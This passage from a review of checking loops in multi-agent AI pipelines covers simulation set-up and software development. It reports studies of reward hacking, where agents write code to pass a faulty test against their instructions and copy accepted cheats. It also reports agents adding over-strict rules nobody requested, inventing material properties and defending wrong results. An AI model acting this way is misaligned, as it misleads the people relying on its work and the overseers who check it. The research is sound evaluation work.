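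The Validator's work is easiest to follow on an L-shaped beam, one of three test problems. The beam is a square of side 1.0 with a square of side 0.6 removed from its upper right corner. The top of the tall left arm is fixed. The user asked for a downward load of 1 newton at the top right corner of the horizontal arm (x = 1.0, y = 0.4). In one run the Scientist spread the load along the right edge from y = 0.369 to y = 0.431, so half of it lay above the arm, in empty space. The Validator returned the description with new coordinates, and the Scientist moved the load to between y = 0.3375 and y = 0.4, just below the corner.

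Two other errors passed both of these loops, and only the Critic caught them. In the first, the user had asked for a limit on the amount of material, but the Scientist had written a limit on stress. The program ran without errors and the optimisation converged. The Critic compared the result with the request, found the wrong constraint and sent the problem back to the Scientist. In the second, the finished design carried its load in the middle of the right edge instead of at the upper end.

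These two errors were already in the problem description, which the Validator had received together with the request. A careful comparison of the two texts would have revealed them before any code existed, although Park and Chung argue that only a comparison of the finished design with the request could have exposed them. The Critic gave the system a second reading of the request by a different model (GPT-4o, where the Validator was GPT-4.1 mini), but this required a complete optimisation run first.

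The Critic did find some faults that came from numbers in the problem description but were visible only in the finished layout. One design had a checkerboard pattern of alternating solid and empty elements, which is a known numerical artefact. The Critic recognised it in the picture and asked for a stronger filter. Another design had large grey areas that were neither solid nor empty.

### A correction that stopped halfway

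Park and Chung's example of the Validator correcting a description by itself contains an error that they don't mention. They print the load's coordinates before and after the correction.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Scientist's first description | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| After the Validator's correction | 1.0 | 0.25 to 0.35 |

The Validator moved the load to the correct edge. It also shortened the loaded strip, because 0.2 is too long for a point load, but kept it centred at y = 0.3. The user had asked for the load at the corner, at y = 0.4. The strip in the first description reached that height, but the corrected strip stops 0.05 short. To reach the corner, a strip of the corrected length would have to run from y = 0.3 to y = 0.4. The Validator then passed the description to the Planner.

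The printed error messages suggest why the Validator missed this error. One message reports a load listed on the "right" edge but placed at x = 0.6, while the right edge is at x = 1.0. Those two entries in the description conflict, so a program can find the error without reading the request. A load centred at y = 0.3 on the right edge conflicts with nothing in the description, so the Validator had to compare the coordinates with the words "top corner" in the request.

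The remaining error is much less serious than the one the Validator fixed. The support is centred at x = 0.2, so moving the load from x = 0.6 to x = 1.0 doubles its lever arm, from 0.4 to 0.8, and so doubles the bending moment at the support. Moving a vertical load up or down leaves that moment unchanged, but it does change the stresses near the load, and the aim was to minimise stress.

In a loop, a partial correction like this can easily pass as complete. A critic that checked only whether the reported error was gone would have approved the new coordinates, so the critic needs to compare the whole corrected description with the request again.

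Even a run that needed no correction contains a similar contradiction. The user asked for a cantilever (a beam fixed at one end) with a load at the bottom corner of the right edge, but the Planner's printed task list puts the load at the midpoint of that edge. The Critic, which receives the task list, rated the problem formulation "good" and approved the design. The Coder also had the Scientist's description, so the program may still have put the load in the right place.

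### What the trials measure

Park and Chung ran TopOptAgents ten times on each of three problems and compared it with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had one pass at each. A trial succeeded if the optimisation converged to a valid design that matched the problem.

| Problem | Single pass | TopOptAgents | Retries in TopOptAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam with the load at an unusual point | 80% | 100% | 0 to 1 |
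| L-shaped beam, minimum stress | 10% | 80% | 2 to 12 |

The third problem was the cantilever, a standard textbook case that a single pass could already solve. The difference of two trials out of ten on the beam with the unusual load could easily be due to chance, but the difference of seven trials on the L-shaped beam is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005, Fisher's exact test).

It is harder to tell how much of that difference comes from the loops, because the models and the pipeline changed together. TopOptAgents used four older or smaller models in different roles, and its Coder started from a skeleton program for a similar problem. When a request mentioned stress, the system added reference material on stress problems, which increased the Scientist's prompt from an estimated 737 tokens to 5,834. The single-pass model had neither the skeleton nor the reference material, and the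 problem with the largest gain was one where the system added that material.

No comparison isolates the effect of the loops. That would require running the same agents, prompts and reference material with the three checks switched off, or giving GPT-5.4 Thinking the same material and the chance to retry. The retry counts give only indirect evidence. The successful runs on the L-shaped beam apparently all needed at least two retries, so the pipeline would have delivered few or no approved designs without its loops. But some of the rejected drafts may have been acceptable, and the counts don't distinguish retries that fixed a crash from retries that corrected a load.

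### Reviewers that act only after a crash

Two other systems do isolate a loop, but their evaluations measure mainly whether the simulation finishes. In *SwarmFoam*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that set up fluid-flow simulations. If a run fails, a Reviewer analyses the first error message, on the view that later errors often follow from the first. If the run succeeds, the Reviewer reports "no error" and doesn't examine the flow. SwarmFoam completed 84 percent of 25 test cases, and switching the Reviewer off reduced the pass rate by 60 percent. This shows that the loop repairs errors that stop a run well, but a run that finished with air entering at the wrong speed would still count as a pass.

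*CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of recovering from a failed structural simulation. Each method ran 50 simple tasks three times, for 450 runs in all. A run counted as complete if it produced at least one image. Human raters scored the images from 0 to 4 without knowing which method had produced them.

| Recovery after a failed run | Runs completed | Average human score |
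|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 2.74 |
| Fixed rules, such as a coarser mesh after a meshing failure | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| A model that reads the error log and rewrites the script | 92.7% | 3.59 |

The model did best on both measures. The advantage of the fixed rules over no recovery was not statistically significant in the human scores (p = 0.17). The model could also run a script up to four times and the fixed rules only twice, which favoured the model. An image is also weak evidence about the simulation's inputs. A rater can see a missing hole or a broken mesh, but in a linear simulation a load of 200 newtons instead of 2,000 gives the same stress pattern, and only the numbers on the scale differ.

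### Wrong simulations that pass physical checks

A system can also test whether a completed result obeys the laws of physics. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) built such checks for simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. One tests whether the increase in stored gas equals the amount injected.

During development, a user asked for gas to be injected at 2 kilograms per second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The language model wrote input files that set the rate to 5 or 10 kilograms per second and didn't stop the injection on time. Injecting 10 kilograms per second for all 3,650 days would have put in 12.5 times the requested amount. The mass balance check still passed, because the simulated reservoir contained all the gas that the simulation had injected. Taverniers and colleagues therefore added checks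 that compare the rate and duration in the input file, and the final amount of gas, with the request.

They also planted seven defects in a valid input file, one at a time, and switched off the checks that normally run before a simulation. Four defects stopped the solver at the start. With the fifth, a porosity of 1.8, the simulation finished but failed the physical checks, since porosity is the fraction of rock that is empty space and cannot exceed 1. The simulations with the other two defects finished and passed. One defect was a negative density for the solid rock, which the checks missed because they covered only the fluid's density. The other gave the sealing layer above the reservoir the same permeability as the storage rock, so it was no longer a seal. The output still matched that of the correct file, presumably because too little gas had reached the layer during the simulated period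 for the difference to matter.

No inspection of that output could have revealed the missing seal. The permeability was a normal value for rock, so it would have passed a test for impossible numbers. To catch the error, a checker has to compare each layer's value with the one the user requested.

*PDE-Agents* (Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen, 2026) found the same pattern in heat simulations. Ten of its tasks used three invented materials whose properties existed only in a database. Without access to the database, the agent completed all ten simulations using properties it had made up. It scored 0.34 on average, where 1 means the conductivity, density and heat capacity are all correct. With the correct values retrieved in advance, it scored 1.00.

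The effect on the results ranged from negligible to severe. In three steady simulations with fixed edge temperatures, the conductivity was wrong by 64 to nearly 100 percent, yet the temperatures were correct to within 0.1 degrees because they depended only on the shape and the edge temperatures. Heat flow does depend on conductivity, so the same input files would have given badly wrong values for how much heat passed through. In a simulation of temperature over time, an invented conductivity made the calculation unstable, and the hottest point reached 2,949 kelvin, compared with 2,000 in the correct run.

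PDE-Agents checks each input file against nine fixed rules before a run. One rule rejects material properties of zero or less. The invented conductivity of 0.15 to 0.35 for a material whose true value was 312 passes that rule, because many real materials have values in that range.

Asking the agent to defend its result may not expose such errors. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes an agent that justified incorrect results with sophisticated and internally consistent physical arguments. Further prompting produced more elaborate justifications but did not correct the physics.

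### Giving checks to fixed code

Taverniers and colleagues conclude from these failures that a language model should read the request and interpret error messages, while ordinary code should do the calculations and comparisons for which someone can write a rule. They tested this division of work using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 attempts in each of four set-ups.

| Set-up, each adding to the one before | Input files with valid structure | Simulations accepted |
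|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation and examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With code that corrects the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With code that calculates starting conditions and controls | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With documentation, the model wrote files that the simulator could read, but they still described the physical problem incorrectly. In the third set-up, for example, all ten attempts at one of the two problems had the wrong initial pressure and temperature. When a fixed routine calculated these from the requested values and the fluid's properties, every attempt passed. That routine was developed using the same two test problems, so the success rate would probably be lower on an unfamiliar problem.

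Fixed checks also miss some errors. One of the system's permeability checks passes if any value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested one. It can catch a mistake in units but would accept a file that assigns the storage rock's permeability to the sealing layer.

To cover such gaps, Taverniers and colleagues tried a language-model critic on 12 pairs of input files. In each pair, one file was valid and the other contradicted a requirement that no fixed check covered. The critic found all 12 contradictions but approved only one of the valid files and sent the rest to a human. Seven of its 12 proposed corrections passed the existing checks, but one of those seven also changed an unrelated setting. The team had decided in advance that the critic must approve at least 11 valid files, so they left it out of the main system. Twelve pairs give only rough rates, but a false rejection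 rate near 90 percent would send almost every simulation to an engineer.

The checker in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* works out which mathematical problem an input file encodes, without using a language model or the solver. The files are for MOOSE, an open-source simulation program. Each component of a file adds a known term to the equations, and the checker adds up these terms. If someone has a correct mathematical description of the intended problem, comparing the two could expose a wrong boundary condition before the run. But if an agent introduced the error when translating the user's words into that description, the file and the description would agree, and the comparison would not reveal the error.

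### Checking one step at a time

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) moves the checks closer to where mistakes arise. It builds a structural simulation in small steps, such as defining the mesh or applying a load. After each step, an agent confirms that the commands ran, then compares the model with the plan by reading values back and looking at rendered images. A step becomes part of the model only if it passes these checks.

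The system solved six benchmark problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10 percent of the published answer. It made 134 repairs, 117 of them within the step that had caused the fault. Eight faults passed the check of their own step and were found later. Two were omissions in the plan and four were departures from it. The other two were conflicts between steps that were each correct alone, so no check of a single step could have found them.

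One of those conflicts, a mismatch of units, caused a run to fail. The agent found it only when extracting the results, and its attempted repair damaged the finished model. In the other failed run, the agent reported a stress of the right magnitude but the wrong sign, confusing tension with compression. The error passed both checks and a review by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the engineer. Comparison with the published answer, which was unavailable during the run, exposed the error immediately. Lei and colleagues recommend fixed checks that cover several steps, which would be best suited to catching the unit mismatch.

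The simulated engineer reviewed the work 134 times and asked for corrections 27 times. All 27 requests concerned what the user wanted, such as the direction of a load or the shape implied by a drawing, not the software. Lei and colleagues didn't run the system without these reviews, so the reviews' effect on the success rate is unknown.

MarkovSim also asks about missing information before it starts. When told only to model "a cube under uniaxial compression", a language model without this stage immediately wrote a complete script. It chose a 10-millimetre steel cube, compressed it by half a millimetre and fixed its bottom face in every direction. With this stage, the agent asked for the size, material and load, and whether the bottom should be free to spread sideways. A cube that can't spread at its base has different stresses from one that can. The first script contradicted nothing in the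 request, which didn't mention supports.

### Which stage can catch which error

The table gives the earliest point at which a check could have exposed each kind of error. Checks often exposed the errors later than that.

| Error | Earliest useful check | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The user didn't specify the supports | Questions before the problem description | An answer from the user |
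| Load at the wrong point, or wrong constraint | Comparison of the description with the request | The user's own words |
| Load on empty space | Fixed rules applied to the description | The geometry |
| Wrong injection rate, or a seal that isn't one | Comparison of the input file with the request | The requested value for each period and layer |
| Invented material property | Comparison of the input file with a database | A trusted value |
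| Different units in two steps | A check that covers both steps | The units used in each |
| Call to a function that doesn't exist | Running the program | The error message |
| Checkerboard pattern | Inspection of the finished design | A picture |
| Wrong sign in the reported stress | Comparison of the result with an independent one | A reference value or a hand calculation |

SwarmFoam's Reviewer and CAX-Agent's recovery methods act only when a run fails, but running the program is the earliest useful check for only one of these errors. A checker that has the user's request or another trusted record could detect most of the others before the solver starts. A critic at the end is still useful as a second reader, as the wrong constraint in TopOptAgents showed, but it should receive the original request and the actual input values along with the picture.

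## Loops in software development by teams of agents

Pipelines that write whole programs divide the work much as TopOptAgents does. One agent turns the user's request into a plan, another writes code from the plan, a third tests the code, and a final check determines whether the program is ready. Each agent starts from the previous agent's output, so an error that one check misses becomes part of the next stage's input.

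### How a misreading becomes an approved program

Suppose the planner in such a pipeline misreads the parking tariff and counts the free half hour as part of the first paid hour. The programmer and the tester both work from the plan, so the function charges 4 pounds instead of 2 for a 75-minute stay and passes its test. The final reviewer approves the program because it matches the plan and the report shows that every test passed.

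| Check | What it compares | What it can find for a 75-minute stay |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the plan | Plan with tariff | The tariff has another reading, under which the fee is £2 |
| Code review | Code with plan | Both give £4 |
| Test run | Output with the tester's expected value | Both are £4 |
| Final approval | Program and test report with plan | Everything agrees |

Only the plan's reviewer could stop this error, by asking the operator a question before anyone had written code. After that, the misreading is harder to notice because the plan is clear, so the programmer and the tester lack the reason to ask that the ambiguous tariff gave a careful reader. Each approval also makes the wrong fee look better established.

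Giving the later checkers the original request would help them catch a misreading of it. Suppose three agents check the work, and each would catch the misreading half the time if it had the request. If all three have the request and their misses are independent, the misreading survives with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. If only the plan's reviewer has it, the misreading survives half the time, however many checks follow. Real agents often share a misreading, so the benefit of giving them all the request would be smaller.

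### ChatDev and MetaGPT

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described one of the first such pipelines. ChatDev divides a project into design, coding and testing. At each step, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out, and the two exchange messages until they agree or reach a limit. In the testing phase, a reviewer reads the program and a system test runs it. MetaGPT, from the same year, also gives its agents the roles of a software company, but its agents follow fixed procedures that human experts wrote.

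To keep its prompts short, ChatDev passes the result of each phase to the next without the conversation that led to it. If two agents had discussed both readings of the tariff before settling on one, the programmer would see only the one they chose. ChatDev also encourages an agent to ask for details before it answers, such as the exact name of a software library, but the other agent in the conversation supplies them, not the user.

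Qian and colleagues measured whether each finished program contained placeholder code, whether it ran, and how similar its code was in meaning to the request. No placeholders appeared in 56 percent of ChatDev's programs, and 88 percent ran. For MetaGPT, the figures were 48 and 41 percent. The similarity scores were close, at 0.80 for ChatDev and 0.76 for MetaGPT.

A parking function that wrongly charges 4 pounds for 75 minutes would do well on all three measures, because it has no placeholders, it runs, and its code is about as similar to the tariff as the correct code would be. Qian and colleagues chose these measures because it is often impractical to write tests for so many kinds of software, but their results are therefore weak evidence of how many errors the reviewers caught. In *UA-ChatDev* (2026), a later variant, code review made up 60 percent of the agents' exchanges about coding,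 but that share measures effort rather than errors removed.

### Three ways for verification to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected traces, which are complete records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. Human experts read 150 traces, listed the types of failure they saw, and refined the definitions until they agreed closely on how to apply them (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A language model then used the definitions to label a larger collection. Its agreement with the experts was somewhat lower, at 0.77.

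The resulting list has 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and verification failures. In the October 2025 revision, which covers 1,642 traces, verification failures make up 23.5 percent of the total.

| Verification failure | Share of all failures | What it would look like for the parking function |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | 6.2% | The agents deliver the function before they have added the daily maximum |
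| No check or an incomplete one | 8.2% | The tester tries only stays of one and two hours |
| Incorrect check | 9.1% | The tester expects £4 for 75 minutes |

In one of the traces, ChatDev wrote a chess program that didn't follow the rules of chess. Its verifier checked only that the code compiled, which was easier than checking whether the program did what the user needed. The verifier had enough information to catch the error, since any current model has learned the rules and could have tried an illegal move. When Cemri and colleagues added a step that compared the finished program with the overall aim of the task, ChatDev's success rate on a set of programming tasks rose by 15.6 percentage points.

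The 23.5 percent is probably a low estimate of what better checking could achieve, because a verifier that had the request might also have caught the effects of misreading it, which are counted in another group. The split among the three types is also less certain than the decimals suggest. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several language models were given the same final answers along with the correct ones, and still disagreed about the detailed causes of failure. Many of the failed runs had finished without an error message, which left the judges little evidence of what went wrong.

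### Agreeing on what "done" means

A pipeline can also put a check between the plan and the code. Rajasekaran's system at Anthropic, cited earlier on agents' leniency towards their own work, has a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Rajasekaran told it to describe the product and the broad technical design but leave out detailed instructions for the code, because a wrong detail would carry over into all the later work.

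A specification written at that level is hard to test, so before each stage of coding, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. In one project, a program for making simple video games, the agreement for the level editor alone contained 27 criteria. Once the code was written, the evaluator used the running application in a browser as a customer would, and also tested the server and the database. It graded several qualities, including functionality and visual design, and sent the work back if any grade was low.

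Misunderstandings are easy to correct at this point because nobody has written any code yet. But the agreement is between two language models, and the user doesn't have to approve it. The planner had turned a one-sentence request for the game maker into 16 features, including sound effects, music and an AI-assisted level designer that the request didn't mention. The evaluator's approval meant that the application met criteria the agents had written themselves. If the planner had misunderstood the user, the 27 satisfied criteria would have given false assurance that the application was what the user wanted.

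Early versions of the evaluator found real faults, dismissed them as minor, and approved the work anyway. They also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read the logs, looked for verdicts that differed from a human judgement, and changed the evaluator's instructions. Evidently, a critic can list faults correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. A designer could have ordinary code reject any draft the critic marks as failing a criterion, but then every false alarm would also cause a rejection.

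The evaluator was best at finding features that the specification required and the application lacked. In a later project, a music production program, it reported after its first check that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that there were no control panels for the instruments or visual editors for the effects. The specification called for all of these. It next reported that the recording button switched on and off but captured no sound. A critic that looked only at a screenshot might well have marked recording as complete. The evaluator had more trouble with problems that it had no criterion for or couldn't perceive. Rajasekaran got stuck in the game maker behind a wall that was too high to jump, and the model couldn't hear the music it was judging.

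Rajasekaran built the game maker with Claude Opus 4.5 and the music program with Claude Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.5, the evaluator caught significant problems throughout a project. Opus 4.6 often handled the same kind of work alone, and for those tasks the evaluator only added cost, so Rajasekaran moved it to the end of the run. The evaluator was still useful for the parts of a project near the limit of what the generator could do.

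All of this comes from one developer's account of a few runs. For the game maker, Rajasekaran compared the full system with a single agent whose game didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a playable game, but it cost over 20 times as much and had a planner as well as an evaluator, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the evaluator's checks.

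### Plans that developers trust too much

A controlled study gives some support to Rajasekaran's worry about detailed plans. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents build 50 Python projects from written requirements. They compared three ways of dividing the work, using the same tools and the same two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

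| Division of work | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 45.7% |
| Developer, then tester | 49.5% |
| Designer, then developer, then tester | 27.7% |

Adding a designer cut the share of requirements met by more than 20 percentage points, even though the developer could still read the original requirements. Zeng and colleagues think the developer treated the design document as authoritative and followed it even where it differed from the requirements. They didn't test this directly, for example by supplying a correct design or presenting the design as a suggestion, and other effects of the design document may have contributed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, projects with a designer had about as much code as those with only a developer and a tester, but the code was spread over twice as many files. Each agent also handed on its work only once, so no critic compared the design with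 the requirements before the developer used it.

The agents' own tests at the end made the code look more reliable than it was. They passed 93 percent of the time, but only 60 percent of the original projects' tests passed after another agent adapted them to the new code. Some of those failures may be errors in the adaptation, but the gap is large. The tester had studied the code before writing any tests, so the gap also fits the finding that tests written with the code in view tend to miss its faults.

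To see how far errors had spread, Zeng and colleagues classified 1,000 unmet requirements from the runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 15.3 percent of them, the feature failed because it depended on another part of the program that was faulty or missing. The other features were absent (32.4 percent), incomplete (18.1 percent) or wrong in themselves (34.1 percent). When the researchers classified the failures by root cause instead, 21.0 percent came from a faulty dependency.

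Both figures count only faults that spread from one piece of code to another. In the classification by root cause, the agents had overlooked a requirement during planning in 27.9 percent of cases and misunderstood one in 22.2 percent. Those errors also passed from one stage to the next, so 15.3 percent understates how often an early mistake reached the finished program. Inadequate testing was listed as the root cause in only 5.7 percent of cases because the classification assigns each failure to the stage where it began. A tester who checked the requirements one by one could have caught many of the other failures.

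### Rules that nobody asked for

More review between stages doesn't necessarily keep errors out of the code. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (Shafin, Rafi and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models on 100 programming tasks. Each task was to write a Python class, a group of related functions that share data. The models worked as a pipeline of agents, in which one wrote a requirements document, another turned it into a design, a third wrote the code from the design, and a fourth tested it. At each stage, agents in other roles commented on the work, and the responsible agent revised it. After testing, the coding agent had up to three attempts to fix the code. For comparison, the same models wrote each class from a single prompt.

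The table gives the results for the single prompt, then for the full pipeline. An over-strict check is code that rejects an input the task allows.

| Model | Classes fully correct | Classes with missing code | Over-strict checks | Errors of logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35 → 21 | 4 → 1 | 0 → 9 | 35 → 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46 → 32 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 6 | 29 → 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21 → 22 | 50 → 2 | 0 → 6 | 18 → 43 |

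The pipeline nearly eliminated missing code, which a reviewer can easily spot by checking a list of required functions. This was a large improvement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had left out a required class in 49 of its single-prompt answers. But the number of fully correct classes rose by only one, because logic errors replaced the missing code.

The over-strict checks show how later agents can come to treat an invented rule as a requirement. In the car-park example, an agent writing the requirements might add a sensible-sounding rule that a stay can't exceed 24 hours. The architect would include the rule in the design. The developer, who works from the design, would make the function report an error for any longer stay, so it would not calculate a fee for a driver who left a car for the weekend. A critic that compared the code with the design would approve the code, and might reject a version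 without the rule.

Shafin and colleagues also ran the pipeline with one stage removed at a time. Over-strict checks appeared in every version, so no single stage caused them. Without the testing stage, the number of fully correct classes fell from 32 to 19 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 22 to 17 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, while GPT-4o mini hardly changed. Testing therefore seems to have removed some errors, even though the full pipeline did worse than a single prompt with two of the three models. Each figure comes from one attempt at 100 tasks, so differences of a few classes could be chance. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

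### Faults that later changes inherit

Programs usually keep changing after they are finished, and each change starts from code that somebody has already approved. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to faults over a series of changes. They divided the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes such as a new feature. An agent had to work through a project's milestones in order, building each one on its own earlier code.

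The score for a milestone combines how much of the new feature works with how little of the old program the agent broke:

```
recall    = new tests that now pass / new tests required
precision = (new tests that now pass + 1) / (new tests that now pass + old tests broken + 1)
score     = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

On average, a milestone had 17 new tests and about 6,200 old ones. An agent that passed 15 of the new tests but broke 30 old ones, about half a percent, would have a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.35, which gives a score of 0.50. Its score would be almost twice as high if it had broken no old tests.

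When agents began each milestone from the original developers' code, they scored above 80 percent. When they built on their own code, the best average score was 38.0 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the steepest drops, from 93.2 to 21.1 percent on the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The tasks were the same, so the difference came from the state of the agents' own earlier code.

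Recall kept growing steadily over the series, while precision levelled off. The agents could still write new features late in a project, but they didn't prevent or repair enough of the damage to old ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, Deng and colleagues followed each broken test until the agent repaired it or the series ended. In later milestones, a growing share of the failures were inherited from earlier milestones or came from tests that could no longer run. Most of these chains of failures began with ordinary logic errors in code that was meant to do the right thing.

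In a loop, a false acceptance is more harmful than it looks at the time. A critic may approve a change that meets its own requirement but breaks something elsewhere. The next generator treats the approved code as sound and builds on it. If the new feature then fails, the critic may attribute the failure to the new code, and the generator may start revising the wrong part. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that checks on each component of a system of agents can't replace a check on the whole.

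Running the old tests after every change is the obvious remedy, and the agents that tested a moderate amount scored best. Agents that repeatedly edited the same files and rarely ran a test scored worst. But Gemini 3.1 Pro tested heavily and still scored low. Deng and colleagues observed these habits without varying them, so agents may also have tested more because their code had problems. They studied single agents with no separate critic, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. The results show how faults persist, but a team with a good critic might stop more of them.

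### When an accepted cheat becomes an example

Approval can also change how other agents behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

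In most of the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Because one test was wrong, the check accepted the cheats and rejected the correct programs. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Luna behaved after seeing different records. The rows come from three separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

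| What the record contained | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. When the label came from the automatic check instead of a reviewer, most agents copied the cheat even if it was marked "rejected".

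Vaid considers two explanations, and the experiments support both. The first is that agents treat acceptance as permission to cheat. With no example in view, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this. The second is that the record shows agents how to cheat. Every honest program failed the faulty test, so the cheat was the only working example of how to pass it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method in the record.

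A generator-critic loop that keeps rejected drafts in context has the same weakness, as Cheng and colleagues' work on wrong drafts also suggests. Starting a new conversation seems to help. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

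The effect varied widely between models and problems. The share of GPT-5.6 Terra agents that cheated rose from 17 to 58 percent when the record contained one accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44 percent of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, compared with 2 percent of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem contained a test that no honest program could pass. Neither is typical of ordinary projects, so the rates are a poor guide to how often cheating would spread in one.

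The timing of a correction mattered. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends running hidden tests and getting warnings to the team before a system labels anything as accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also stop agents from copying them, but Vaid leaves that for future experiments.
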